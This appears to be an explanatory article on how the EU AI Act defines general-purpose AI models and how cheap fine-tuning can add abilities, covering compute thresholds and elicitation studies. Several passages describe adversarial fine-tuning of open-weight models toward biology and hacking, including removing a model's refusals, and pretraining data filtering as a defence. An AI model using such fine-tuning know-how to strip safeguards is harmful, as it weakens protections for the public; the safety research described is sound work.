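# Legal definitions of general-purpose AI and abilities gained through fine-tuning

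## What is a general-purpose AI model, and what does fine-tuning do to one?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do many different kinds of task, such as answering questions, writing code and summarising reports. The European Union's 2024 AI Act places duties on the companies that supply such models, and lawmakers and officials in the United States have written comparable categories into statutes and policy. Anyone writing such rules has to decide which models they cover. But a model's abilities can change after its release. Anyone who has a copy can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. This sometimes gives the model a new ability for very little money.

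Suppose a company sells a language model for one job, translating English product manuals into German. The model returns a German translation of whatever a user types. A buyer downloads the model, collects 20,000 example questions and answers about household appliances, and trains the model on them for less than an hour on one rented graphics processor. The model now answers customers' questions in German. Should regulators have classed the original model as general-purpose when the company released it?

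A regulator who tested the product as sold would have found only a translator. Yet the buyer added little. Nearly everything the model needed to answer in German, from grammar to facts about washing machines, was already there, because the company had trained it on a broad collection of text before narrowing it to translation. That is a reason to look beyond the advertised use. But almost any language model can learn a new task from examples, so a rule that counted everything a model could learn would put the maker of a modest translation tool under the same duties as the maker of a chatbot, because of uses that somebody else might one day train into it.

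How serious this worry is depends on how much a cheap round of training can add to a model's abilities, which has to be measured, and on when the law counts the added abilities. Legislators can count them when they classify a model, when they require a company to assess the model's risks, or only once someone has modified the model.

### Models and systems

The AI Act treats a model as a component of an AI system, which is the finished thing that people use. Under recital 97 of the Act, which the European Commission relies on in its published answers to companies' questions, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system. The translation model, for example, is a file of numbers that becomes part of a system when someone builds it into a website with a text box and a login.

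Definitions do not always separate AI models clearly from AI systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", many of which defined a model only by its relation to a system. For today's neural networks, the paper proposes defining a model as its trained parameters and its architecture. The parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine the model's output, and the architecture is the plan by which the model combines them. The paper defines a system as the model plus everything around it, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

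A buyer can change what the translator does without changing the model, by writing new standing instructions, connecting it to a database or filtering its output. Fine-tuning does change the model, because it alters the parameters. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court had to separate an app from its underlying model. The court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It blamed the developers rather than the model because the app's own components had prompted the model to produce it.

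### How a model learns, and learns again

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and repeatedly predicts the next token. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the parameters encode a great deal of grammar, factual knowledge and patterns of reasoning, most of it useful for tasks that nobody planned for.

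Fine-tuning runs much the same procedure on far fewer examples. It can narrow a general model to one task, as the translation company did, or broaden a narrow one again, as its customer did. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters. A lighter method freezes them and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The best-known version is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. To a table of d × k parameters in the original model, LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, one d × r and the other r × k, where r is small. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million parameters; an adapter for it with r = 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. The buyer can share the adapter as a small separate file or merge it into the original model. Because the adapter consists of trained parameters, it seems to fall on the model side of the line that Sun and colleagues draw, even when it is shared separately.

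A developer can get a similar result through distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a strong model, the teacher. The buyer in the example might have had a commercial chatbot write the 20,000 answers. The student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it, so counting only the computation used to train the student leaves out the source of much of its ability.

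Who can do these things depends on how a company releases its model. If the weights are open, anyone with suitable hardware can download and fine-tune them, and the developer can't monitor this or take the copies back. If the company offers access only through an interface, the weights stay on its servers. It can then refuse to offer fine-tuning, or sell it as a service and screen the examples that customers submit. Distillation is harder to prevent, because ordinary use of the interface produces the outputs used to train a student model. The European Commission's questions and answers on its guidelines for general-purpose models list both downloads and interfaces among the ways of placing a model on the EU market under the AI Act.

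### Displayed and reachable ability

A model's displayed ability is what it can do as released, without further training. This includes anything it can be prompted to do. If an unusual instruction gets the translator to write a poem, then writing poems was already a displayed ability, even if the company had never noticed it.

Reachable ability is what a model could do after further training within a stated budget. Let R(M, B) be the set of tasks that model M could perform competently after the best training that budget B allows. With a budget of zero, R is the displayed ability, and it grows as B grows. The definition must include a budget because, with unlimited money, a buyer could overwrite every parameter and in effect train a new model. All models of the same design would then have the same reachable ability, and the term would not distinguish between them. A budget may cap computation,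 money, data or hours of skilled work, and the choice affects which abilities count as reachable. For example, training on 20,000 answers that only a handful of specialists could write takes the same amount of computation as training on 20,000 answers about washing machines, but the specialist answers are harder to obtain.

A failed attempt at fine-tuning is weak evidence that an ability is unreachable, since another choice of examples or settings might have worked. A single copy may also be unable to combine all the reachable abilities, because training for one task can damage performance on another. The appliance assistant, for example, may have become a worse translator. A model that can learn any one of a hundred tasks, but needs a separate copy for each, is less capable than a model that performs all hundred at once, and it is not obvious that a law aimed at generality should treat them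 alike.

### Counting computation

Regulators often use the amount of computation spent on training as a stand-in for ability, because developers can count it before anyone has tested the model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers perform on decimal numbers. For language models a standard estimate is

C = 6 × P × D

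where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes in training, counting repeats. The six has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes roughly twice as many again, which makes four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller costs, such as the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text to each other.

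If the translation model has 2 billion parameters and the company trains it on 10 trillion tokens, then C = 6 × (2 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly above the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a rule of thumb for generality. The buyer's 20,000 examples average 500 tokens and training goes through them twice, so D is 20 million tokens and C is 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the compute used in the original training. A processor that sustains 2 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 19 years for the company's training run and 20 minutes for the buyer's.

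If both parties train the same parameters, P cancels out and the ratio of their operation counts equals the ratio of their token counts. Training an adapter instead saves a lot of memory but reduces the operation count by only about a third, to roughly 4 × P × D, because every token still has to pass through the whole frozen model. The formula also excludes the labour of collecting examples, which in a small project can easily cost more than the processor time.

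### What classification costs a company

The AI Act sets separate duties for systems and for models. The duties for systems depend mainly on how they are used. The Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes safety requirements on high-risk systems, such as some used in border control. Certain other systems, including chatbots, must disclose that they are AI. The rest have no obligations under the Act. According to the European Commission, they were estimated to make up 85 per cent of systems when the Act was first proposed. A tool that translates appliance manuals is unlikely to be high-risk. If the model inside it is not general-purpose either, its developer has few or no obligations under the Act.

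If the model is general-purpose, the developer becomes its provider and has a second set of duties, however the model is used. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of late July 2026, contains four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

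These are mostly duties to keep records and disclose them. They are a real burden for a small firm, though a far lighter one than safety testing. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make public its weights and the information on its architecture and use, are exempt from the first two duties and need no representative. The European Commission adds that the licence must involve no monetisation, so the translation company, which sells its model, would not qualify. As a result of the exemption, the models that outsiders can most freely retrain are often those whose providers owe the least documentation.

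A third layer of rules covers models with systemic risk, meaning general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, about 80 times the compute of the translation model, and the Commission can also designate models below that figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not belong in the class. Providers of models in the class must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

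A buyer who fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model seldom takes on a provider's legal obligations, because the European Commission treats those who modify a model as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

### Dates and enforcement

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, offered to work with providers, especially those that had signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out ways to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase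 Begins*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office began using its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties. Mätzler takes the requests to mean that the Office expects companies to have already checked their models against the criteria for generality and systemic risk. A company with a borderline product, like the translator, therefore has to judge first whether its model meets the criteria and be ready to defend its answer.

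In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for systems in regulated products, to August 2028. It did not change the definition of a general-purpose AI model, the systemic-risk class, the provider duties, the fines or the dates for models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), written after the amendments, still gives August 2027 as the deadline for older models. The only change to the chapter on models is that the Commission, which still judges whether a code of practice is adequate, can no longer approve one by a formal implementing act. The regulation also gives the AI Office sole supervision of most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, built the underlying model.

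One new provision does address modification, although it applies to AI systems rather than models. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned the sale of AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, and also systems that lack adequate safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". The regulation does not define a significant technical modification, so it is unclear whether 20 minutes of fine-tuning would count as one.

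## How much ability can cheap fine-tuning add?

Twenty minutes of fine-tuning can change a model a lot or hardly at all, depending largely on what the model learned in pretraining. A few examples may bring out a skill the model already has but seldom uses, while teaching it a new skill usually takes more data. Either way, fine-tuning may make the model worse at something else.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes bringing out abilities, where extra training mainly makes the model more likely to do things it could already do, from teaching, where training enlarges the set of things it can do. The training method alone does not determine which occurs. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked examples, and good enough examples can teach it something new. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems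 and a program rewards the successful attempts, which may only strengthen behaviors the model already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions for telling the two effects apart.

### Early estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad survey of ways to improve a finished model that used a common unit. It collected published results and compared gains on different tests by how much more compute the developer would have needed to reach the same score by ordinary training. If a model trained with C operations and then improved matches an unimproved model trained with C′ operations, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

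Most of the improvements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent as much compute as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. One team taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, using about 0.1 per cent of its training compute. The model then beat GPT-3, which was trained with 20 times as much compute, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates.

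However, the gains were often narrow. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions used about 0.3 per cent as much compute as its original training. On tests of following instructions, the improvement was equivalent to training with more than 3,900 times the compute, but many other language tests showed no improvement, so that figure does not measure the model's general ability. Developers now routinely make many of these improvements before release, which leaves fewer for someone who downloads a model today to add.

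### Bringing out a skill

The best-known recent example, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), concerns reasoning. The paper fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. It then tested the fine-tuned model with and without a further technique that makes the model reason for longer before it answers.

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | With longer reasoning as well |
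|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems from a school mathematics competition) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (500 competition problems) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

The training took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training, so the run used no more than about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Muennighoff and colleagues say pretraining used trillions of tokens. By the formula C = 6 × P × D, even 2 trillion tokens would have taken 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tuning therefore used less than 1/15,000 of the pretraining compute, and perhaps much less.

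The most dramatic-looking result, on AIME, comes from a small test, where the model went from 8 correct answers to 15. The seven hours also leave out most of the work. Muennighoff and colleagues gathered 59,029 questions, had one of Google's Gemini models write the solutions, and picked the final 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. The model scored 36.7 per cent on AIME when they picked 1,000 at random instead, and 26.7 per cent, no better than before training, when they picked for variety alone. Training on all 59,000 took 394 processor-hours and brought no clear gain over the chosen 1,000. A budget that counts only computation would therefore be the same for a good set of 1,000 examples as for a useless one.

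Muennighoff and colleagues think so little training was enough because the model had already seen large amounts of reasoning in pretraining, which the examples merely activated. Several smaller experiments support this explanation. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single maths problem raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on 1,200 problems gave the same score. Using one problem saves more data than compute, since the model works on it repeatedly, but the compute can be cheap too. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) spent $9 on training and testing to improve the reasoning performance of another model of that size by more than 20 per cent, reaching 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024.

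In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted only 13 parameters of a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion, and the model scored 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Those 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much storage as a short line of text. That is too little to hold the arithmetic the problems require, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the parameters that stayed fixed. The method worked only with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

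A more direct check is to let the original model try each problem many times. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does this for 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved 23.5 per cent of them on a single random try and all 29 within 64 tries. In short training runs, much of the improvement came from putting answers in the format the test required.

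This kind of fine-tuning can turn a task that a model fails by any practical standard into one that it performs well, even when the correct answer was already somewhere among the original model's outputs. The AI Act's definition depends on whether a model performs tasks competently, and a model that is right one time in four isn't competent at school arithmetic. Somebody has to pick out the correct answer, which is easy in a test with an answer key and difficult for a customer who wants to know the answer. Taking the most common answer does not always help. Muennighoff and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 64 answers per question from their original model, and it still fell short of the fine-tuned version. Regulators may therefore miss what fine-tuning can add even if they test the original model harder.

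### Teaching a new skill

Fine-tuning can also enable a model to solve problems that the original model fails to solve in many tries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies problems at or beyond the limit of a model's ability and adds guidance from a teacher during training on them. This training increased the share of problems that Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models solved within 256 tries, as well as the share they solved at the first attempt. The teacher provided at least some of what the models lacked. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 more steps of training without a teacher raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, counting correct answers in any format, which is a modest gain for a much longer run.

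OpenAI ran a test of this kind with far greater resources before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. That budget is at least 100,000 times what Wang and colleagues spent.

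Biology scores rose substantially on several tests. Most of the improvement came from web browsing and the loss of the model's refusals. Further training can remove refusals from an open-weight model with little damage to its abilities. The tuned model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models scored about the same.

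The hacking results were weaker. After training on 264 challenges from hacking contests, the model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It solved none of the exercises on simulated computer networks without hints. Other approaches added at most four percentage points. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too soon on promising ideas, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to carry out long tasks, and Wallace and colleagues think this is why more training in one field helped so little. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field, meaning a level that would significantly increase existing routes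 to severe harm.

The experiment is good evidence that money alone doesn't guarantee a large gain, particularly when a developer has already brought out most of what its model can do. It is weaker evidence of a limit on what fine-tuning can add, because Wallace and colleagues had a fairly small set of training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also suggest that training the model on documents removed from its original data might have achieved more than reinforcement learning.

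### Filtering the training data

If fine-tuning mostly brings out what pretraining put in, a developer can limit the abilities a model can reach through fine-tuning by leaving data out of pretraining. Removing only some of the data on a subject may not be enough. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found it about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose developers made no such cut.

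O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered more aggressively. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some models they first removed documents containing terms associated with biological weapons, about 8 or 9 per cent of the total under the stricter filter. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the removed material, and about as well on other subjects. This gap largely remained after O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, 0.055 per cent of the number used in the original training. Methods that try to suppress knowledge after pretraining failed after at most a tenth as much further training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid that suppression, but did not restore the knowledge missing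 from the filtered models.

Relative to pretraining, this fine-tuning used at least eight times as much computation as Muennighoff and colleagues used, and it achieved far less. This is probably because their model could already reason, whereas the filtered models had to learn a body of facts. O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 300 million tokens much of a barrier in itself. The training took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 to rent, and anyone who can do that can train for longer. The researchers expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing time. The test questions and datasets they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make.

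The filtered models still answered questions about the removed subject well when given a passage containing the answer. This counts as a displayed ability. Filtering therefore limits the knowledge stored in a model much more than its ability to use material that someone supplies.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the effect of filtering in terms of compute. They removed medicine, a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing whole documents made the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. Removing individual medical tokens, wherever they occurred, made it about as good as one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, while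 their results in other sciences and the humanities hardly changed.

An outsider would not necessarily need 7,000 times as much compute to restore the medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much medical text several treated models needed to match an untreated one. They also tested their own method, which trains the model throughout pretraining to predict medical text badly. The models below have about 1 billion parameters and were pretrained on roughly 20 billion tokens.

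| How the developer limited medical knowledge | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Filtering, then suppression after pretraining | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| Filtering out individual tokens | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| Filtering, plus suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 0.01% |

By this measure, document filtering failed after about a hundredth of the share that O'Brien and colleagues' filters withstood. The two experiments used different subjects and model sizes, but they probably differed more in what they measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a model needed to predict medical articles as well as the untreated one, and a model can improve at that partly by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical writing. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. In Glarou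 and Jaggi's tests, the models with suppression during pretraining remained worse at medical questions than the models with only filtering, even after training had continued well past the point at which their predictions had caught up. The two measures would give a regulator very different answers about whether a little fine-tuning could add a skill, and factual questions seem more relevant to a law about competent performance.

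Glarou and Jaggi's best method withstood more than five times as many tokens of retraining in their largest model as in their smallest, but the largest had also gone through about nine times as much pretraining. As a share of pretraining, the amount it withstood fell from about 0.017 to 0.01 per cent. Under any rule that measures modifications as a fraction of the original compute, such as the EU's one-third rule, the same amount of retraining will count as a smaller change as models grow.

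Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried filtering on a much larger scale in October 2026. Its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model's ability to exploit software flaws rise steadily during this further training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among its reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

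On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software, Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent, and the released K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts removed 9.5 points of a 57-point gain, or about a sixth. The gain that remained presumably came from improvements in general programming and in working through long tasks. This further training was not cheap fine-tuning, and the scores do not show how quickly an outsider could regain the 9.5 points. But they suggest that filtering works less well for a skill like hacking, which draws on many other skills, than for a body of facts such as medicine.

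### Old skills and breadth

If a legal definition requires a wide range of tasks, it matters whether fine-tuning brings out old skills or teaches new ones. In a narrowed model like the translator, a small mixed set of examples might bring out several old skills at once. Teaching new skills is more likely to proceed subject by subject, with new data to pay for each time. Any old skills lost during fine-tuning reduce the range of tasks the model can do.

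*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) documents such losses by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models found correct answers more reliably, but every line of reasoning they used was already present in the originals. Given many tries, the originals also solved some problems that the trained versions no longer could. Training does not always cause such losses, though. Wallace and colleagues report that their training largely preserved the general reasoning of gpt-oss, and the teacher-guided training described above widened the range of problems that models could solve.

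Gains on a benchmark also don't show that a model has become general. The experiments described here measured improvements in mathematics, science questions, medicine, biology or hacking. None of them took a model that could do only one thing and counted how many different tasks a single copy could perform after training. For the manual translator and its buyer, the results make it plausible that cheap training would add one useful skill, and perhaps several, but they don't show whether one cheap round could turn the translator into a competent all-round assistant.

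### Models that were narrow from the start

Like the translator, the models in all of these experiments, including the filtered ones, began with broad training on text. A weather model instead learns from records of temperature, pressure and wind, a genome model from DNA sequences, and a protein model from chains of amino acids. Such models have little or no ordinary language for fine-tuning to bring out. To make one answer questions about washing machines, a buyer would have to teach it grammar, vocabulary and facts from almost nothing, and might do better to start with a different model.

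The filtering experiments are the nearest comparison, but they probably make the task look easier than it is. A language model trained without medical text has still learned grammar and some biology, so it has relatively little left to learn from medical text. A weather model has no such background in language or biology. Speech recognition models are harder to compare because, to transcribe recordings, they must learn a good deal about which words tend to follow one another. How much this knowledge would help with other language tasks would depend on how much text the model was trained on, and its developer could not measure the benefit by testing its transcripts alone.

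## How does the EU decide that a model is general-purpose?

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model without setting a numerical threshold. Recitals 97 to 99, in the Act's preamble, add some explanation, and the European Commission has published guidelines with a rule of thumb and examples.

### The wording of Article 3(63)

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model must be one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". The European Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that this wording lists the relevant factors but gives companies no specific criteria to apply to their own models.

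The Act does not define "significant generality". Recital 97 describes generality as one of a model's "key functional characteristics", so it depends on what the model does rather than how its developer built it. Formally, generality is a separate condition from the range of tasks a model can perform, and a model that lacks it is not general-purpose. But in the Commission's examples, the range of tasks alone decides whether a model is general-purpose, and it is hard to imagine a model that performs a wide range of distinct tasks without being general. The word "displays" suggests an ability the model already has. "Capable of" is looser, and it is disputed whether it could cover abilities that a model has yet to learn.

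The phrase about tasks requires that the model perform them competently, that there be a wide range of them, and that they be distinct. The Act sets no pass mark for competence and no minimum number of tasks, and it does not explain how to count them. For example, translating manuals into German is presumably one task, but translating them into all 24 official EU languages might count as one task or 24.

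Programming raises the same difficulty. The AI Office's draft approach, published in April 2025 as *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, suggested that a model trained only on computer code might fall outside the definition because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The July guidelines leave this example out, and a footnote in them counts code as a kind of text. So it is unclear whether writing a program, finding a fault in one and explaining one to a beginner are three tasks or one.

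The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The European Commission counts models offered through downloads, interfaces or cloud services, models built into an application, and models that a company uses only in internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service it provides to others. The translation company therefore could not avoid the definition by keeping the model on its own servers and selling only translations.

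Integration into "downstream systems" is the part of the definition most clearly concerned with what other companies later do with a model, but integration does not require further training. The condition also excludes very little, because even narrow models can meet it. A transcription model, for example, can be built into telephones, meeting software and court recording systems, but the Commission does not regard it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well.

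The definition mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the training data itself, as in the pretraining of a language model. The Act introduces this kind of training with the word "including", so it is an example and not a requirement. Recital 97 also mentions reinforcement learning.

Finally, the Act leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 limits this exception to models used solely for those purposes, and adds that the Act applies as usual once a model is placed on the market. The exception doesn't depend on who made the model, so a university that placed a general-purpose model on the EU market could not rely on it. The translation company probably could rely on it for the broadly trained language model it had before narrowing its product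 to translation. That model might well have been general-purpose if the company had sold it, but it was a step in development.

### A billion parameters

Recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU law, but they do not create duties of their own. Recital 98 comes closest to a measurable test. It states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, "should be considered" to have significant generality and to perform a wide range of tasks competently. As the AI Office pointed out in its draft, the recital does not specify how much data counts as large.

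Read literally, recital 98 would cover many specialist models. For example, a developer can train a weather model with a billion parameters by self-supervision, because each hour's measurements provide the correct answer to a forecast made from the hour before. A model's size and training method do not show how many subjects it has learned about.

Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of general-purpose models, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video and so suit many different tasks. The Commission based its rule of thumb on the scale described in recital 98 and the types of output listed in recital 99.

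### The indicative criterion

Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

The European Commission considered it impossible to list every ability a general-purpose model must have, because such models vary so much. It also wanted a test that many companies, including small ones, could apply cheaply. Training compute is fairly easy to estimate, and it combines the two quantities in recital 98, parameters and data, into one number. Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but the April draft called them "too immature" to be a reliable basis for classification. The Commission describes compute as an imperfect proxy for generality.

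An obvious weakness of the proxy is that repeating training data raises the compute without adding any new subject matter. One of the language models that the Commission used to set the threshold has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. That comes to about 10 trillion tokens and about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the same compute as if every token had been new.

Distillation has the opposite effect. For models outside the systemic-risk class, the guidelines count only computation that contributes directly to updating the model's own parameters, so the computation that went into a teacher model does not count towards its student's total. A student with 1 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens of a strong chatbot's answers, would total 3 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the threshold, however much it had learned from its teacher.

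The Commission includes models that generate text or speech because they can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it believes that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video models usually do less, but includes those that work from text because they can produce almost any picture a user describes, which makes them useful for many tasks.

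Between April and July, the Commission also changed what the criterion covers. The draft criterion covered text and images but not speech, so a model trained only on speech could qualify only on other evidence, such as benchmark results showing that it matched general-purpose text models. The July criterion treats speech as language, adds video, and limits images to those generated from text.

### Estimating the compute

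The guidelines give two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the hardware, multiplying the number of processors by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. The annex applies this to an image model that took 200,000 processor-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 processor-seconds, to train. The processors averaged 50 per cent of their peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the total is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

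For language models a company can instead use the formula C = 6 × P × D. One model in the annex has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

This model exceeds the Commission's threshold although it has well under the billion parameters mentioned in recital 98. Another language model in the annex has 3.8 billion parameters, more than six times as many, but it falls below the threshold because training it on 3.3 trillion tokens took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Recital 98 suggests that the larger model is general-purpose, provided that 3.3 trillion tokens counts as a large amount of data.

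A company has to judge, as best it can, that its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. The translation model's 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP is 20 per cent above the threshold, so the true figure could be above or below it.

### From 10^22 to 10^23

The April draft proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. The AI Office based it on four models with roughly a billion parameters or somewhat more that took between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Three of the four took less than 10^23 FLOP.

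In July the European Commission explained in a footnote that academic groups or non-profit organisations had trained several of its earlier examples only for research. It decided that these examples did not represent the models the Act should cover. The final annex drops the two smallest training runs and adds six other models. Seven of the eight models listed were trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, and the highest figure is 6.5 × 10^23.

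The change shows how much depends on the undefined "large amount of data" in recital 98. For a model with one billion parameters, 10^22 FLOP corresponds to about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 to about 17 trillion. In effect, the Commission raised the amount of data it considers large tenfold in three months. One of the discarded examples, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, would have been presumed general-purpose under the draft but not under the final criterion.

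The change was due to commercial practice, not new evidence about what models of different sizes can do. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as the compute typically used, at the time of writing, to train a billion-parameter model on a lot of data. Developers may well train small models on even more data in future, or get the same abilities from less data. Either trend would weaken the link between the threshold and generality.

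### Overriding the criterion

The legal definition takes precedence over the criterion, which is only a rule of thumb. "Exceptionally", a model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose because it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, or a model that fails the criterion is general-purpose because it has both qualities.

The April draft called its threshold a rebuttable presumption, meaning that it would decide the matter unless there was evidence to the contrary. The final guidelines drop that term for their threshold of 10^23 FLOP, though the Act itself creates a presumption at 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk. The change may make little difference to a company that believes its model is an exception, since it would still need evidence in case the AI Office asked. The guidelines do not prescribe a particular test for producing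 it.

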